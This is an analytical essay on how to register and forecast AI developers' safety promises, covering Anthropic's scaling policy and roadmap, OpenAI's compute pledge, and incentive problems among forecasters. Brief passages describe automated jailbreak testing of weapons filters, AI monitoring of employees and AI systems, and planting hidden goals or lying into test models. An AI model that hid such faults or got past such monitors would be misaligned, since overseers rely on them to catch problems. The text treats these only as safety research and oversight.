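In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of safety tests three days past the three-month limit in its own policy. It then extended the limit to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. A register would mark the tests "kept late" and record the new limit in a separate, dated entry.

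The resolver also needs some rules for applying the verdicts:

- Judge the original wording first. If the developer changed the goal before the deadline, give the new version its own verdict. A forecast that the developer would meet the original goal was wrong, even if the developer meets the new one.
- Split a goal with several parts into separate questions when it enters the register.
- Ignore a withdrawal that comes after the deadline, because by then the developer had either done the work or it hadn't.
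- Record the developer's reason for a change, but don't let it affect the verdict.
- Say whose evidence the verdict relies on.

A commitment that applies only under some condition stays open until the condition arises or the developer withdraws it.

### The existing report cards

Outside groups have already graded developers' promises, though none used verdicts like these. In the most systematic attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House had secured from 2023 onwards. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had met the indicator.

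The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13.3%). Two scorers worked separately at first and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). Two people who awarded points at random about half the time would agree on roughly half the scores, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. For instance, it's hard to say what would count as "advancing privacy".

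The main objection to the rubric is that it measures disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, so a company could have excellent security, keep the details secret and score zero. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and for many of them "cannot be determined" would be a fairer verdict. The scoring could also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, but several of them don't make models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

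Sixteen companies also agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies with "red lines" for severe risks by February 10, 2025. Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the companies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and found that ten hadn't publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

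These grades combine whether a company published a policy with how good the policy was. The Midas Project criticised even the better policies for vague risk thresholds, but a company can keep a promise to publish a policy by publishing a weak one. A register would record separately whether the company kept its promise and any criticism of the policy. Its maintainers would also need to keep checking after the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 companies with published policies, when 20 had made the Seoul commitment.

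The broadest report card is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. The grading scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
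| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Most of the index covers safety practices whether or not the company promised them. The indicators include military use of AI, answering the institute's survey, and endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. A company could keep every promise it had made and still lose marks on all three. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores. The index is still very useful for tracking promises because 35 of its 37 indicators are carried over from the previous edition, which makes it easier to notice when companies backtrack. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause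 if their models became too dangerous.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's pledge was the best known of the four. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of AI capability and the safety measures each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those measures in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that didn't include this commitment.

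Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

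Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would force the company to stop work, its staff are under pressure to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. This is a serious problem for any promise that depends on the promiser's own judgement.

Critics replied that the new policy is little more than a request for trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He objects that Anthropic only has to make a strong argument that its models are safe, and that it decides for itself what counts as strong. He also points out that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

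Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, but came to think that admitting the truth was better than keeping a commitment Anthropic wouldn't follow. They had already thought a pause was unlikely. A footnote in the old policy also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. They still worry that Anthropic now sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

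The verdict on the pause commitment is "dropped" because Anthropic rewrote the policy rather than invoking the escape clause, though it may have had good reasons. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but this was never in doubt and doesn't commit it to pausing.

A shadow forecast would have helped most in a case like this. Some specialists thought Anthropic would probably never pause, while other people were making decisions assuming it would. The most useful question in 2024 would have been "Will Anthropic's policy still contain the pause commitment on January 1, 2027?" Asking whether Anthropic would pause would have been less useful, because the circumstances that required a pause might never have arisen. If forecasters had given the commitment, say, a 40% chance of surviving, someone choosing an employer partly because of the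 commitment would have known how much weight to give it.

### Anthropic's roadmap, goal by goal

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, along with a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap lists dated goals for security, preventing misuse, alignment (making sure that models don't cause harm of their own accord) and government policy. Publishing the roadmap is a commitment, but the items on it are safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress".

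Anthropic's roadmap has a log of changes, and an archive of old versions, *Previous goals*, preserves the original wording and dates. Together they already do much of what a register would, so outsiders can grade the goals too. This table shows the status of the goals in early December 2026. Anthropic set the goals in February unless the table gives another date.

| Goal | Original date | Changes | Anthropic's verdict | Independent verdict |
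|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects and set further goals for each | April 1, 2026 | None | Completed "by April 2nd" | Kept |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, then set a new goal or announce that there won't be one | April 1, 2026, plus six weeks for the follow-up | None | Completed; report finished March 29, no new goal | Kept |
| Publish a set of ambitious policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | None | Completed "as of July 8" | Kept (late, if the proposals came out after July 1) |
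| Mock secure research environment, Phase 1: list the components needed and make a first estimate of costs and timelines (set April 2) | May 15, 2026 | May 5: moved to September 30. The roadmap then showed September 15 by mistake until July 29 | Completed September 30; "broadly achieved" | Changed before the deadline; new version partly kept |
| Prototype of "provable inference" (set April 2) | September 30, 2026 | October 19: renamed "inference verification" | Completed September 30; achieved "in full" | Cannot be determined |
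| Uphold Claude's constitution through checks on training data and models | October 1, 2026 | July 10: new rule for when to publish updates | Retired October 19, with no overall grade | Partly kept |
| Find weaknesses in safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do | January 1, 2027 | None | Completed October 6 | Kept early, on Anthropic's evidence |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | Open |
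| Move towards an "eyes on everything" state for AI development inside the company | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | Open |
| Improve security across the board | July 1, 2027 | October 19: added goals for data centres and platform security | Open | Open |
| Publish a policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators (set October 19) | December 15, 2026 | None | Open | Open |
| Publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not (set October 19) | January 15, 2027 | None | Open | Open |

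The mistaken September 15 date shows why a register should save old copies of a page. An outsider who relied on the June version of Anthropic's roadmap would have marked the project late two weeks before its correct deadline.

### Where the grades differ

With ten days left, Anthropic moved the deadline for the mock secure environment. The project was meant to simulate working under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the outside world. Anthropic explained that it wanted the people involved to work on general security improvements first, and had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two.

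Anthropic may have good reasons for changing a goal. In its roadmap, it promises only to try not to weaken goals "because we simply can't execute". But it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a team couldn't finish or was given other work, since almost any project will fail if a company moves the staff elsewhere. The reason for changing a goal therefore shouldn't affect the verdict on it.

By October, Anthropic had built a prototype environment, listed the controls it needed and started using some of them. It also planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon, despite its doubts in May. In some ways this was more than Phase 1 required. However, Anthropic had set aside most of the work on physical security, which was part of the project's description, and its update doesn't mention a finished estimate of costs and timelines. "Partly kept" seems the best verdict, although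 someone who read Phase 1 narrowly could reasonably choose "kept".

The other security project aimed to sign a model's outputs to prove which set of weights had produced them. This would make it much easier to catch an attacker who secretly altered the model. Anthropic says its prototype runs on the systems that serve customers and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. The original goal was a method for "reliably, provably" signing outputs, but in the update that reported this prototype, Anthropic stopped calling the technique "provable" because it thought the word suggested a narrower approach than necessary. To decide whether the project succeeded, the resolver would have to know whether the prototype proves that an output came from particular weights or only makes this likely. Anthropic could settle this with a short technical description.

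The constitution goal is the most complicated of the seven. Claude's constitution is a public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The goal had several parts, and Anthropic's final update covers most of them:

- Keep the public version up to date. Anthropic says it did.
- Check a representative sample of training data against the constitution. Anthropic did this at first, but stopped doing it routinely because it found nothing that other reviews had missed.
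- Assess models' behaviour, partly with interpretability (methods for studying what happens inside a model). Anthropic says interpretability evidence now appears in all its recent reports on new models.
- Thoroughly test its own arguments that the models are aligned, for example by checking whether its methods catch models deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic did some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

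Anthropic deserves credit for the admission in the last item, but the admission means that the goal was only partly met. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline, which doesn't change what it had done by October 1.

Anthropic had also stated "high confidence" in the parts of the assessment work that didn't involve interpretability and only "moderate confidence" in the parts that did. By its own account, the interpretability work went well and the clearest shortfall was in testing its arguments, which falls mainly under the work it had been more confident about. This is a good reason to record confidence separately for each part of a goal.

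The July rewording also warrants its own entry. Anthropic originally planned to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of making them internally. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the changed version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it allows a longer delay. If Anthropic changed the constitution in January and deployed the first such model in June, publication would be due by April under the old wording and by September under the new one.

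Retiring the goal also left the roadmap with no alignment goal that has a target date. Anthropic still plans to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, and says it is thinking about which goals would work best. Until it publishes some, outsiders have very little to forecast on alignment, which is probably where they would most like a forecast.

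### The goal Anthropic finished early

Anthropic's clearest success was in red-teaming, or attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders for "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to help with something it should refuse. Its goal was to develop an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders combined at getting past the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

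Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders' results from April 20 to September 11. Across 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the humans had weeks or months.

This is much better evidence than "broadly achieved", because Anthropic had described the comparison in February and reported the result in numbers. But the test covered only filters for biological weapons, and beating the best attempt on each question isn't quite the same as finding everything that hundreds of people could find together. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had promised only a fuller blog post later. An outside evaluator could check the result by watching the system attack a new filter.

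### Forecasting the goals that remain

Anthropic's record gives forecasters a starting point for the open goals. Six goals had passed their deadlines by early December. Independent verdicts found that Anthropic kept three of them, while Anthropic's own verdicts counted five as completed. The six exclude the red-teaming goal, which finished early because it went well. Including it now would bias the record upward, because any goal due January 1 that is going badly is still open.

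With so few cases, a simple correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The next goal then has a 4/8 (50%) chance of success based on the independent verdicts and a 6/8 (75%) chance based on Anthropic's. The choice of grader therefore changes the forecast by 25 percentage points before the forecaster considers the goal itself.

The wording matters even more for "eyes on everything". Anthropic wants complete, central records of all its critical AI development work, and wants AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. If the resolver requires records of all such work by January 1, the chance that Anthropic meets the goal is probably below 50%, since two of the three goals it kept mainly required it to write something. But the goal's title is only about "moving toward" this state, which almost any progress would satisfy.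 Anthropic could help by stating now what share of the work the records have to cover. Its aim to complete "a strong majority" of its planned security improvements by July is similarly vague, since a strong majority could mean 60% or 90%.

Some of these goals may also have become commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists things that "we will" do once AI can dramatically accelerate research, including achieving "eyes on everything", completing significant security projects and carrying out systematic alignment assessments. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had reached this threshold. Williams and Freund read the similar list in version 3.0 as a commitment to pursue the roadmap's goals. However, a footnote describes the list as an overview that adds no separate plans, and the list gives no deadlines. The register should therefore list "eyes on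 everything" twice, as a safety goal due on January 1 and as a possible commitment that took effect in November with no deadline.

Anthropic also made a prediction that outsiders can already check. In its roadmap, it expected "most of the goals" to be complete by the time AI reached that threshold, which it thought could happen as soon as early 2027. AI reached the threshold earlier than that. Of the six pieces of work named in the roadmap, three were more or less finished in November (the security projects, the red-teaming and the policy proposals), one was partly done (the alignment work) and two were still open. Anthropic therefore fell slightly short of its prediction, probably because AI progressed faster than it had planned for.

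### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", which means keeping AI systems under control when they are much smarter than people. The company's safety goal was to solve the core technical problems within four years, and it committed to devoting 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the work.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, both leaders of the team resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune then reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter. Its sources weren't sure how to calculate the figure, which could have meant a fifth of the total every year or much smaller amounts that added up to a fifth over four years.

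The evidence points strongly to "dropped" for the pledge as most people understood it. A strict resolver might wait until July 2027, because OpenAI said it would spread the work across other teams and has never published how much computing power alignment research receives. The pledge has also become much easier to keep. According to OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, the company had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023 and 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, about 2% of the 2025 figure. OpenAI may use this calculation if it claims next summer that it kept the pledge.

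OpenAI never formally withdrew its four-year goal, but the core problems remain unsolved with seven months to go. Forecasters would probably have given the goal a low chance of success from the start, and OpenAI itself called it incredibly ambitious. The resignations, more than three years before the deadline, would have lowered forecasts further. A forecast of whether OpenAI would keep its computing pledge would have been more valuable. OpenAI could have chosen to keep that pledge, so outsiders had no obvious reason to expect it to fall short.

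### Amodei's aim for interpretability

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That would be very useful, since researchers might be able to tell from a model's internals that it had learned to behave well only during tests.

"By 2027" most naturally means before January 1, 2027, which is less than four weeks away, and Anthropic will probably not meet the goal by then. Its constitution goal was only for interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", which is far less than detecting most problems. In February, Anthropic had just moderate confidence of achieving even that. The October update says that interpretability has become an important part of its assessments, but doesn't say how many problems it finds.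 Some readers will take "by 2027" to mean by the end of that year, in which case the goal is still open.

A fair test would need models whose problems are known to someone. An outside group could take 40 models and secretly train faults into half of them, such as a hidden goal or a habit of lying about one subject. Anthropic's researchers would then examine all 40 using only interpretability methods. They might pass if they found at least 15 of the 20 faulty models and wrongly flagged no more than two of the others. Anthropic already trains misaligned models to test its own methods, so it has much of what it would need. The test would give forecasters a definite result to predict, though passing it wouldn't prove that the methods can find problems nobody thought to plant.

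## How developers and forecasters could distort the check

AI developers have reasons to project dates that are too early or too late. An early projection helps a company raise money, recruit people who want to be there for the projected advance, and get politicians' attention. A late or modest projection makes regulation seem less urgent and is easier to beat.

Investors in AI have similar reasons to distort their forecasts. Masayoshi Son runs SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI. According to Caruso, who sells a competing estimate, Son said in 2024 that superintelligence was about ten years away and had cut that to about two years by mid-2026. Caruso also reports that Son said he had made the first estimate long on purpose. Over the same period, SoftBank circulated a pitch deck that used superintelligence to support its valuation. If this account is right, a reader who corrected for hype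 by adding a few years to Son's first date would have moved it further from his actual view.

A company can also sound confident to investors and cautious to regulators in the same month, so the register should record the audience for each statement. If a developer consistently gives investors earlier dates than it gives regulators, readers will know that at least one set is inaccurate. The gap could be innocent, because different people write the documents and lawyers edit some more than others.

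### Six ways for a developer to look better

| Move | Sign that reveals it | Countermeasure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Readers asked separately disagree about what would count | Publish draft criteria and give the developer 30 days to correct them | The developer can ignore the draft and later say it never agreed |
| Easy targets | Outsiders gave the target a 90% chance or more | Compare the developer with outsiders and ignore its hit rate | Outsiders can't see how close the developer already is |
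| Redefinition | The success announcement and the archived projection use different words | Judge the original wording first | The original goal may no longer be worth reaching |
| Declaring success early | The announcement comes before any outsider has seen the evidence | List the result as "claimed" until a resolver decides | Journalists won't wait for the resolver |
| Publishing only favourable data | Measures appear in one report and vanish from the next | Agree beforehand which figures the developer will report | The developer can propose the figures that already look best |
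| Ceasing to publish | An expected update doesn't arrive | Mark the series "discontinued" and keep forecasting the outcome | Nobody can score a projection that doesn't exist |

Easy targets are the most difficult of these distortions to detect, because a developer may have already met a target before announcing it. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it. In those weeks, the company could have published a projection that some model would reach Mythos's test scores by summer. Outsiders might have given that a 20% chance, and Anthropic would have looked far-sighted. There is no sign that it did this, but the registrar should ask every developer to state in writing whether an internal system already meets the target. A company could lie, but it would risk being exposed by former employees or by evaluators, who sometimes see internal records.

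Selective data can mislead even if every published number is correct. Suppose a company tracks 20 unrelated measures of how much AI helps its research, and each has a 10% chance of showing an impressive jump in any quarter through luck alone. The chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so a company that picks its headline figure afterwards will usually have good news. If it has to name one measure at the start of the quarter, that chance falls to 10%. The figure that would settle how much AI helps may also be missing, as with the intervention rate for OpenAI's longer research tasks.

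Redefined goals are hard to judge fairly because developers often have good reasons for changing them, as Anthropic may have had when it changed its goal for a mock secure environment. If outsiders judged only the original wording, they might reward a company for finishing a project it now considered pointless. Giving the new version its own verdict helps, but a developer that changes its goals often will still receive many poor verdicts, even if the changes were sensible.

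Companies can also use several definitions at once. Caruso describes a second definition of AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, tied to a level of profit. According to Caruso, the two companies narrowed that clause in late 2025 and deleted it in April 2026. Anyone who records a projection about "AGI" should therefore note which definition the speaker meant, rather than assume it is the one the company used last year.

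### How companies steer stock analysts

Accounting researchers have studied similar behavior for decades. Stock analysts forecast a company's quarterly earnings, and investors react when the company reports more or less than the forecast. Suppose analysts start the quarter expecting $1.05 a share. The company's managers hint that business is slow, the analysts lower their forecast to $0.99, and the company reports $1.00. The company has beaten the forecast with earnings that would have disappointed investors three months earlier.

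Managers gain most from this if they are about to sell shares. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) looked for the pattern in 53,653 quarterly results of American companies from 1984 to 2001. It split the results by whether the company's directors and officers, as a group, sold more shares than they bought in the 20 trading days after the announcement.

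| | Insiders were net sellers | Insiders were not |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly results | 35,287 | 18,366 |
| Company met or beat the last forecast | 66% | 54% |
| Forecast began too high but ended at or below the result (share of those that began too high) | 27% | 21% |

The difference remained after allowing for the company's size, growth and profits. Companies that were about to issue new shares were also more likely to beat the forecast. The timing also fits. Analysts' early forecasts were too high throughout the period, but their typical final forecast fell below the result only in the 1990s, when it was usually about a cent too low. By then, companies were paying executives much more in share options, and a 1991 rule change let executives sell the shares as soon as they exercised their options.

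An important weakness of the study is that Richardson and colleagues couldn't observe what managers told analysts. Insiders might simply sell after a lucky quarter has pushed up the price. The switch from too high to too low within one quarter looks more like managers steering forecasts than luck, but it doesn't prove that they did. Other accounting researchers found signs that companies guide forecasts down to just beat them, but not that they do so more when managers are selling. The gap of 12 percentage points is also modest, and most companies beat the last forecast even when their insiders weren't selling.

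An AI developer could talk down its own chances to lower a shadow forecast and make its later success look more impressive. For example, it might announce a milestone for the end of next year, which outsiders give a 60% chance. Over the following months, its researchers mention in interviews how hard the last part is proving, and the outsiders lower their forecast to 30%. If the company then succeeds, it can claim that hardly anyone believed it would. Scoring the outsiders' first forecast, made soon after the announcement, removes most of the benefit. Logging forecasters' conversations with the developer would also help, because readers could see whether a revision followed a briefing.

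The comparison has limits. Stock analysts depend on managers for information and, during the study period, often worked for banks that wanted the company's business. A panel of several hundred experts without such ties would be much harder to steer. But accountants audit a company's earnings, whereas an AI developer may both define the milestone and measure the result, so it has less need to steer the forecasters.

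Developers also may not want low expectations. A company whose investors value its long-term prospects may gain more from projecting an early date than from beating a late one. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) consider the reverse of the earnings game, in which managers guide forecasts up so that the company deliberately misses them. This could suit a company that is about to buy back its own shares and wants a low price. Similarly, a developer that wanted regulators to worry less might be happy to miss a projected date.

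### Why forecasters exaggerate

Outsiders can distort the check without any help from developers. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 60% in 2028 and 20% in 2029. Each has to name one year, and those who name the right one share publicity worth $100,000.

If all ten say 2028, each can expect 0.6 × $100,000 / 10, or $6,000. But one who switches to 2029 can expect 0.2 × $100,000, or $20,000, because she wouldn't have to share. Others will follow until two forecasters say 2027, six say 2028 and two say 2029. Each can then expect $10,000, and nobody gains by switching. A newspaper reader would think the forecasters disagree, although all ten believe the same thing.

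This is a simple version of the model in Laster, Bennett and Geoum's *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). They assume that occasional users of forecasts are drawn to whoever did best last time, while regular users watch accuracy more closely. The model implies that the more a forecaster's pay depends on publicity, the further she will stray from the consensus.

To test this, they used 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from the Blue Chip survey between 1976 and 1995. Forecasts by independent forecasters, whose income depends on their reputations, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. The average difference was 0.37 points for economists at industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning. The independents also had the largest errors. Of the 38 firms with long records, four beat the consensus in the first decade and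 ten in the second, but none did so in both.

Forecasters might also stray from the group because they honestly disagree or are less skilled. Laster and colleagues accept that real differences of opinion exist, and the type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed. They also mention the cruder "Rolodex hypothesis", that a forecaster can profit from an extreme view without ever being right, because journalists know whom to call when they want a pessimist. In AI, a forecaster could fill such a role by always predicting superintelligence within two years, or by always calling it impossible.

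Established forecasters may be the boldest. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that as economists in a *Business Week* survey got older and better known, their forecasts became less accurate and further from the consensus. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, their growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus with every ten years of experience, which is noticeable when growth is usually 2% or 3%.

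However, *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) had already contradicted an early version of this result with data from another survey, and attributed the disagreement to a difference in method. *Business Week* prints forecasters' names beside their numbers, while the Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't reveal who made which forecast. If this difference explains the disagreement, hiding names until the outcome is known would remove much of the temptation to show off. The organisers could still keep the names privately and publish each person's record later.

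### Why forecasters copy each other

Other forecasters hide their disagreements with their peers because they would lose more by being wrong alone than they would gain by being right alone. Suppose a consultant's peers all say that a milestone won't arrive by 2028, and she thinks it will. If she says so and is right, she gains $10,000 of new business. If she is wrong, she loses a contract worth $50,000. If she agrees with her peers, she neither gains nor loses business, because clients won't drop her for a mistake that everyone made. On average, she gains by speaking up only if she is more than 83% sure (50/60), so if she is 80% sure that her peers are wrong, she will still agree with them in public.

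Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen analyse both kinds of behaviour in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). In a winner-takes-all contest, forecasts spread out too much. Forecasters who want to seem well informed to an audience that takes their forecasts at face value shade them towards what everyone already believed. If the audience expects this shading, it disappears, but the forecasts become less precise. The same person might therefore exaggerate in a tournament and stay close to the consensus in a report to clients.

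Copying damages a shadow forecast more than exaggeration. Forecasters who exaggerate for publicity tend to err in both directions, so their errors partly cancel, and the Blue Chip consensus had a root mean squared error 22% below the average forecaster's. But if nine people copy the first to answer, the median is one person's opinion and looks like strong agreement. The organisers should therefore collect all the answers before showing anyone the results, though people could still copy a forecast they have read elsewhere, including the developer's own.

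At least some odd forecasts are probably ordinary human error rather than a response to incentives. According to *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, individual forecasters tend to revise their numbers too much, but so do people who don't forecast for a living and have no clients to impress.

### Money, former employers and access

A 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, as described by Laster and colleagues, found that economists forecasting exchange rates leaned towards outcomes that would benefit their employers. Laster and colleagues didn't find this bias in their own data on growth forecasts, but hardly any employer wants low growth. Forecast dates for AI milestones are more like exchange rates, because an early date is good for some organisations and bad for others.

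Developers already pay for some of the measurements that forecasters rely on. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the very hard mathematics test in AI Digest's survey, and had access to most of its problems. Epoch AI, which built the test, disclosed the funding only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score in December 2024, and later admitted that it should have been more open. The score may still be accurate, but people who forecast FrontierMath results before the disclosure didn't know that a company with a stake in those results had paid for the test.

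The obvious rule is that nobody who forecasts or resolves a question about a developer should take its money, but this would be harder to apply to former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, worked at OpenAI before he helped write *AI 2027*, and left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Former employees may have shares that gain value from forecasts of early dates, or a grievance that makes them expect the worst. They also know how these companies work, and a panel without them would lose some of its best-informed members. It seems better to publish each member's past employers and shareholdings, and to show the median forecast with and without people connected to the company.

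Developers could also influence forecasters more subtly, by controlling their access. Richardson and colleagues cite press reports of managers who shunned analysts after unfavourable forecasts, and research arguing that this pressure can lead analysts to publish forecasts that differ from what they believe. In research described by Washington University in St. Louis, analysts kept their earnings forecasts low enough for managers to beat and put the good news in the text of their reports. Clients had to read the whole report to get the full picture, because the headline number was skewed.

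An evaluator with access to a developer could also publish a tactful probability and give its funders a franker one. To discourage this, forecasters could promise that their published probability is the only one they give anybody. A fixed-term agreement would stop a developer from ending access the week after an unwelcome forecast, but not from declining to renew it. The best protection is to include some forecasters who never had access and so can't lose it. If forecasters with access move towards the developer's view and the others don't, either the inside evidence is good or those with access are favouring the developer to keep it, and only the outcomes can show which.

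### Betting on inside information

Prediction markets are vulnerable to insider trading. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, citing *Wired*, reports that OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on markets such as Polymarket. The company did not identify the employee or the trades. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. This pattern looks suspicious but doesn't by itself prove that the traders were insiders.

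In a larger case, American prosecutors and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission brought parallel actions against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, on May 27, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*. They allege that he made about $1.2 million by betting with confidential data on what people had searched for that year. On September 2, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). These are still allegations, and the bets were not about AI milestones.

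The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets provide a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. An insider's bet does move the price towards the truth, but a shadow forecast is supposed to give an outsider's view. If OpenAI's employees set the price on an OpenAI milestone, a close match between the price and the company's projection would not independently support the projection.

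Insiders may also be able to cause the outcome they bet on. An engineer who has bet that a model won't come out by June could delay the release by reporting another bug in May. Before a funding round, the company could bet on its own milestone to make it look more likely to investors. This would be very cheap advertising if $20,000 were enough to push the price in a quiet market from 40% to 70%.

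A scorer who uses market prices should therefore average them over the week or two after the projection, and leave out markets with little trading. Staff of the developer, evaluators with access and resolvers should all agree not to bet. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) reports a similar case at an accounting firm, so the risk extends beyond developers' employees. But a ban is hard to enforce when people can trade from anonymous accounts.

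### Forecasts that change the outcome

If a respected panel gives a 70% chance of automated AI research by 2028, investors may put more money into AI and rival companies may hurry, which would bring the date forward. A government might restrict training in response to the same forecast, which would push the date back. Nobody can be sure in advance which reaction will be stronger. If the panel gives a developer a low chance of keeping a promise, embarrassment may lead the developer to keep it.

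Researchers call a forecast performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that, under fairly mild conditions, a forecaster who knows how people will react can still publish a forecast that turns out right. She has to find a fixed point, a number that remains true after everyone has read it.

Suppose a milestone would have a 20% chance if forecasters published 0%, and every extra 10 points in the published forecast attract enough investment to add 5 points to the real chance. Calling the published probability p and the real chance q:

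q = 0.2 + 0.5p

The honest forecast is 40%, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, but it no longer gets the best expected Brier score. The expected score is still (p − q)² + q(1 − q), but the forecaster can now change the second term, which measures how unpredictable the event is. If she says 40%, she expects 0 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If she says 0%, the real chance falls to 20%, and she expects 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20. She gets a lower, and therefore better, score for a forecast she knows is false, because publishing it makes the milestone less likely and easier to predict.

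The effect is much smaller when the forecast has less influence on events. If every 10 points in the forecast add only half a point to the real chance, and the honest answer is still 40%, the forecast with the best expected score is about 39.4%. Almost no AI forecast is likely to move events more than that, so the problem is negligible for most milestones. It could matter for a forecast that a government has promised to act on.

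With promises, by contrast, a lower forecast tends to raise the chance of success. Suppose the real chance is 0.9 − 0.5p, where p is the forecast. The honest forecast is then 60%, and the best score comes from 57.5%, so even a strong effect gives forecasters only a weak reason to misreport.

*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, shows that ordinary proper scoring rules generally stop rewarding honesty once a forecast can affect the outcome. For yes-or-no questions where that influence is limited, scoring rules can be designed so that the best answer is as close as you like to a fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate after its own influence is counted. This isn't possible for questions with three or more outcomes. That is a reason to ask yes-or-no questions about anything a forecast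 might sway, rather than ask for a spread of probabilities over several years.

In practice, the instructions to forecasters matter more than an unusual scoring rule. The organisers should ask for the probability of the event given that the panel's forecast is public. Otherwise, some forecasters will ignore the reaction to its publication and others will guess at it.

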